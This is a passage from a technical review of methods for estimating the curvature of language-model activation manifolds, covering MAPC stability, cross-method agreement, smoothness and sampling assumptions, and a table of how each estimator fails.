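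A stable curvature estimate can still be inaccurate. Kaufman and Azencot recalculated MAPC on random subsets of each neighbourhood and found that its spread stabilised when the subsets reached 1,024 points. If they drew the subsets without replacement from the 1,024 near-copies, the largest subsets were all identical, so the spread had to be zero. Even if the drop in spread was real, all the subsets could share the same bias.

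Agreement between methods, such as the correlation of 0.98 between the two curvature estimates in Gemma 2, has the same limitation. An error in d can affect several methods at once, and curvature can cause that error. In one of the curvature tests in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, local PCA's dimension estimates deteriorated more than most as the curvature parameter increased.

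To find out why two methods disagree, an analyst can run both on two samples from a synthetic manifold of known shape: one dense and noise-free, the other with the same number of points as the real activations and similar noise. If the methods disagree on the dense, clean sample, they measure different things. If they disagree only on the realistic sample, estimation error is the better explanation.

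### Assumptions about smoothness and sampling

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* states its smoothness conditions unusually clearly. Within a neighbourhood, the manifold must have three continuous derivatives, and both the second fundamental form and the third derivatives must stay below fixed limits. The limit on third derivatives bounds the error of a quadratic approximation. Such conditions are enough for most local methods and do not require the whole layer to form one smooth manifold.

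Mabrok makes a much stronger assumption, that every activation lies on a smooth, connected manifold, but lists ways this could fail. When context settles the meaning of an ambiguous word, the activation may move quickly between distant regions. Memorised examples may form isolated spikes. A small change of input may also make a different attention head dominate, which the paper describes as a discontinuous jump. In GPT-2, this should be a rapid change rather than a jump, because the attention weights and the activation function are smooth. The curvature there would be finite but could be enormous. A few such places could dominate the average curvature, or the sample could miss them.

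The smoothness assumption does not hold for ReLU networks, since all their bending is at creases and corners. When a method fits a function to the data, the smoothness comes from the analyst's choice of function. Bouss and colleagues, for example, build smoothly varying coordinates from a trained normalizing flow, so their calculation returns a finite curvature whether or not the recorded activity is smooth.

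The table lists what each method needs and what tends to go wrong otherwise.

| Method | Smoothness it assumes | Sampling it needs | Error when this fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning angle | Successive activations follow a smooth path | Steps short compared with the bends and long compared with the noise | The angle approaches 120 degrees whatever the surface |
| Dimension gap | One connected, smooth manifold | Nearly constant density out to the second neighbour | Flat clusters and crossing flat pieces look curved; an ID estimate that is too low widens the gap |
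| Geodesic distance ratio | Folds further apart than neighbouring points | Dense coverage without holes | Shortcuts make the manifold look flat; zigzags and detours make it look curved |
| Quadratic surface fit | Nearly constant second derivatives within a neighbourhood | At least d(d + 3)/2 neighbours on the manifold, spread in all tangent directions | The result depends on the size of the patch, or describes inputs that never occur |
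| Tangent variation | Little rotation within each neighbourhood | Low noise, an accurate d and similar spacing in the layers compared | Noise or a d that is too high looks like rotation; shared neighbours hide real rotation |
| Local PCA residual | A nearly quadratic surface within a neighbourhood | Clearly more neighbours than components, and low noise | Too few neighbours force the residual to zero; noise on a flat sheet can look like bending |
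| Curvature from a pullback metric | A twice-differentiable map that loses no direction along the manifold | Continuous coordinates that stay on the data; no dense sample | ReLU networks give zero almost everywhere; lost directions give huge or undefined values |
| Fitted curve or surface | A function as smooth as the manifold, with the right topology | Closely spaced values of the known variable, and averages that do not merge different curves | The result shows the ripples or stiffness of the fitted function |
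| Ball volumes | Nearly constant curvature across each ball | An accurate density and many points per ball | Positive and negative regions cancel, and noise can reverse the sign |
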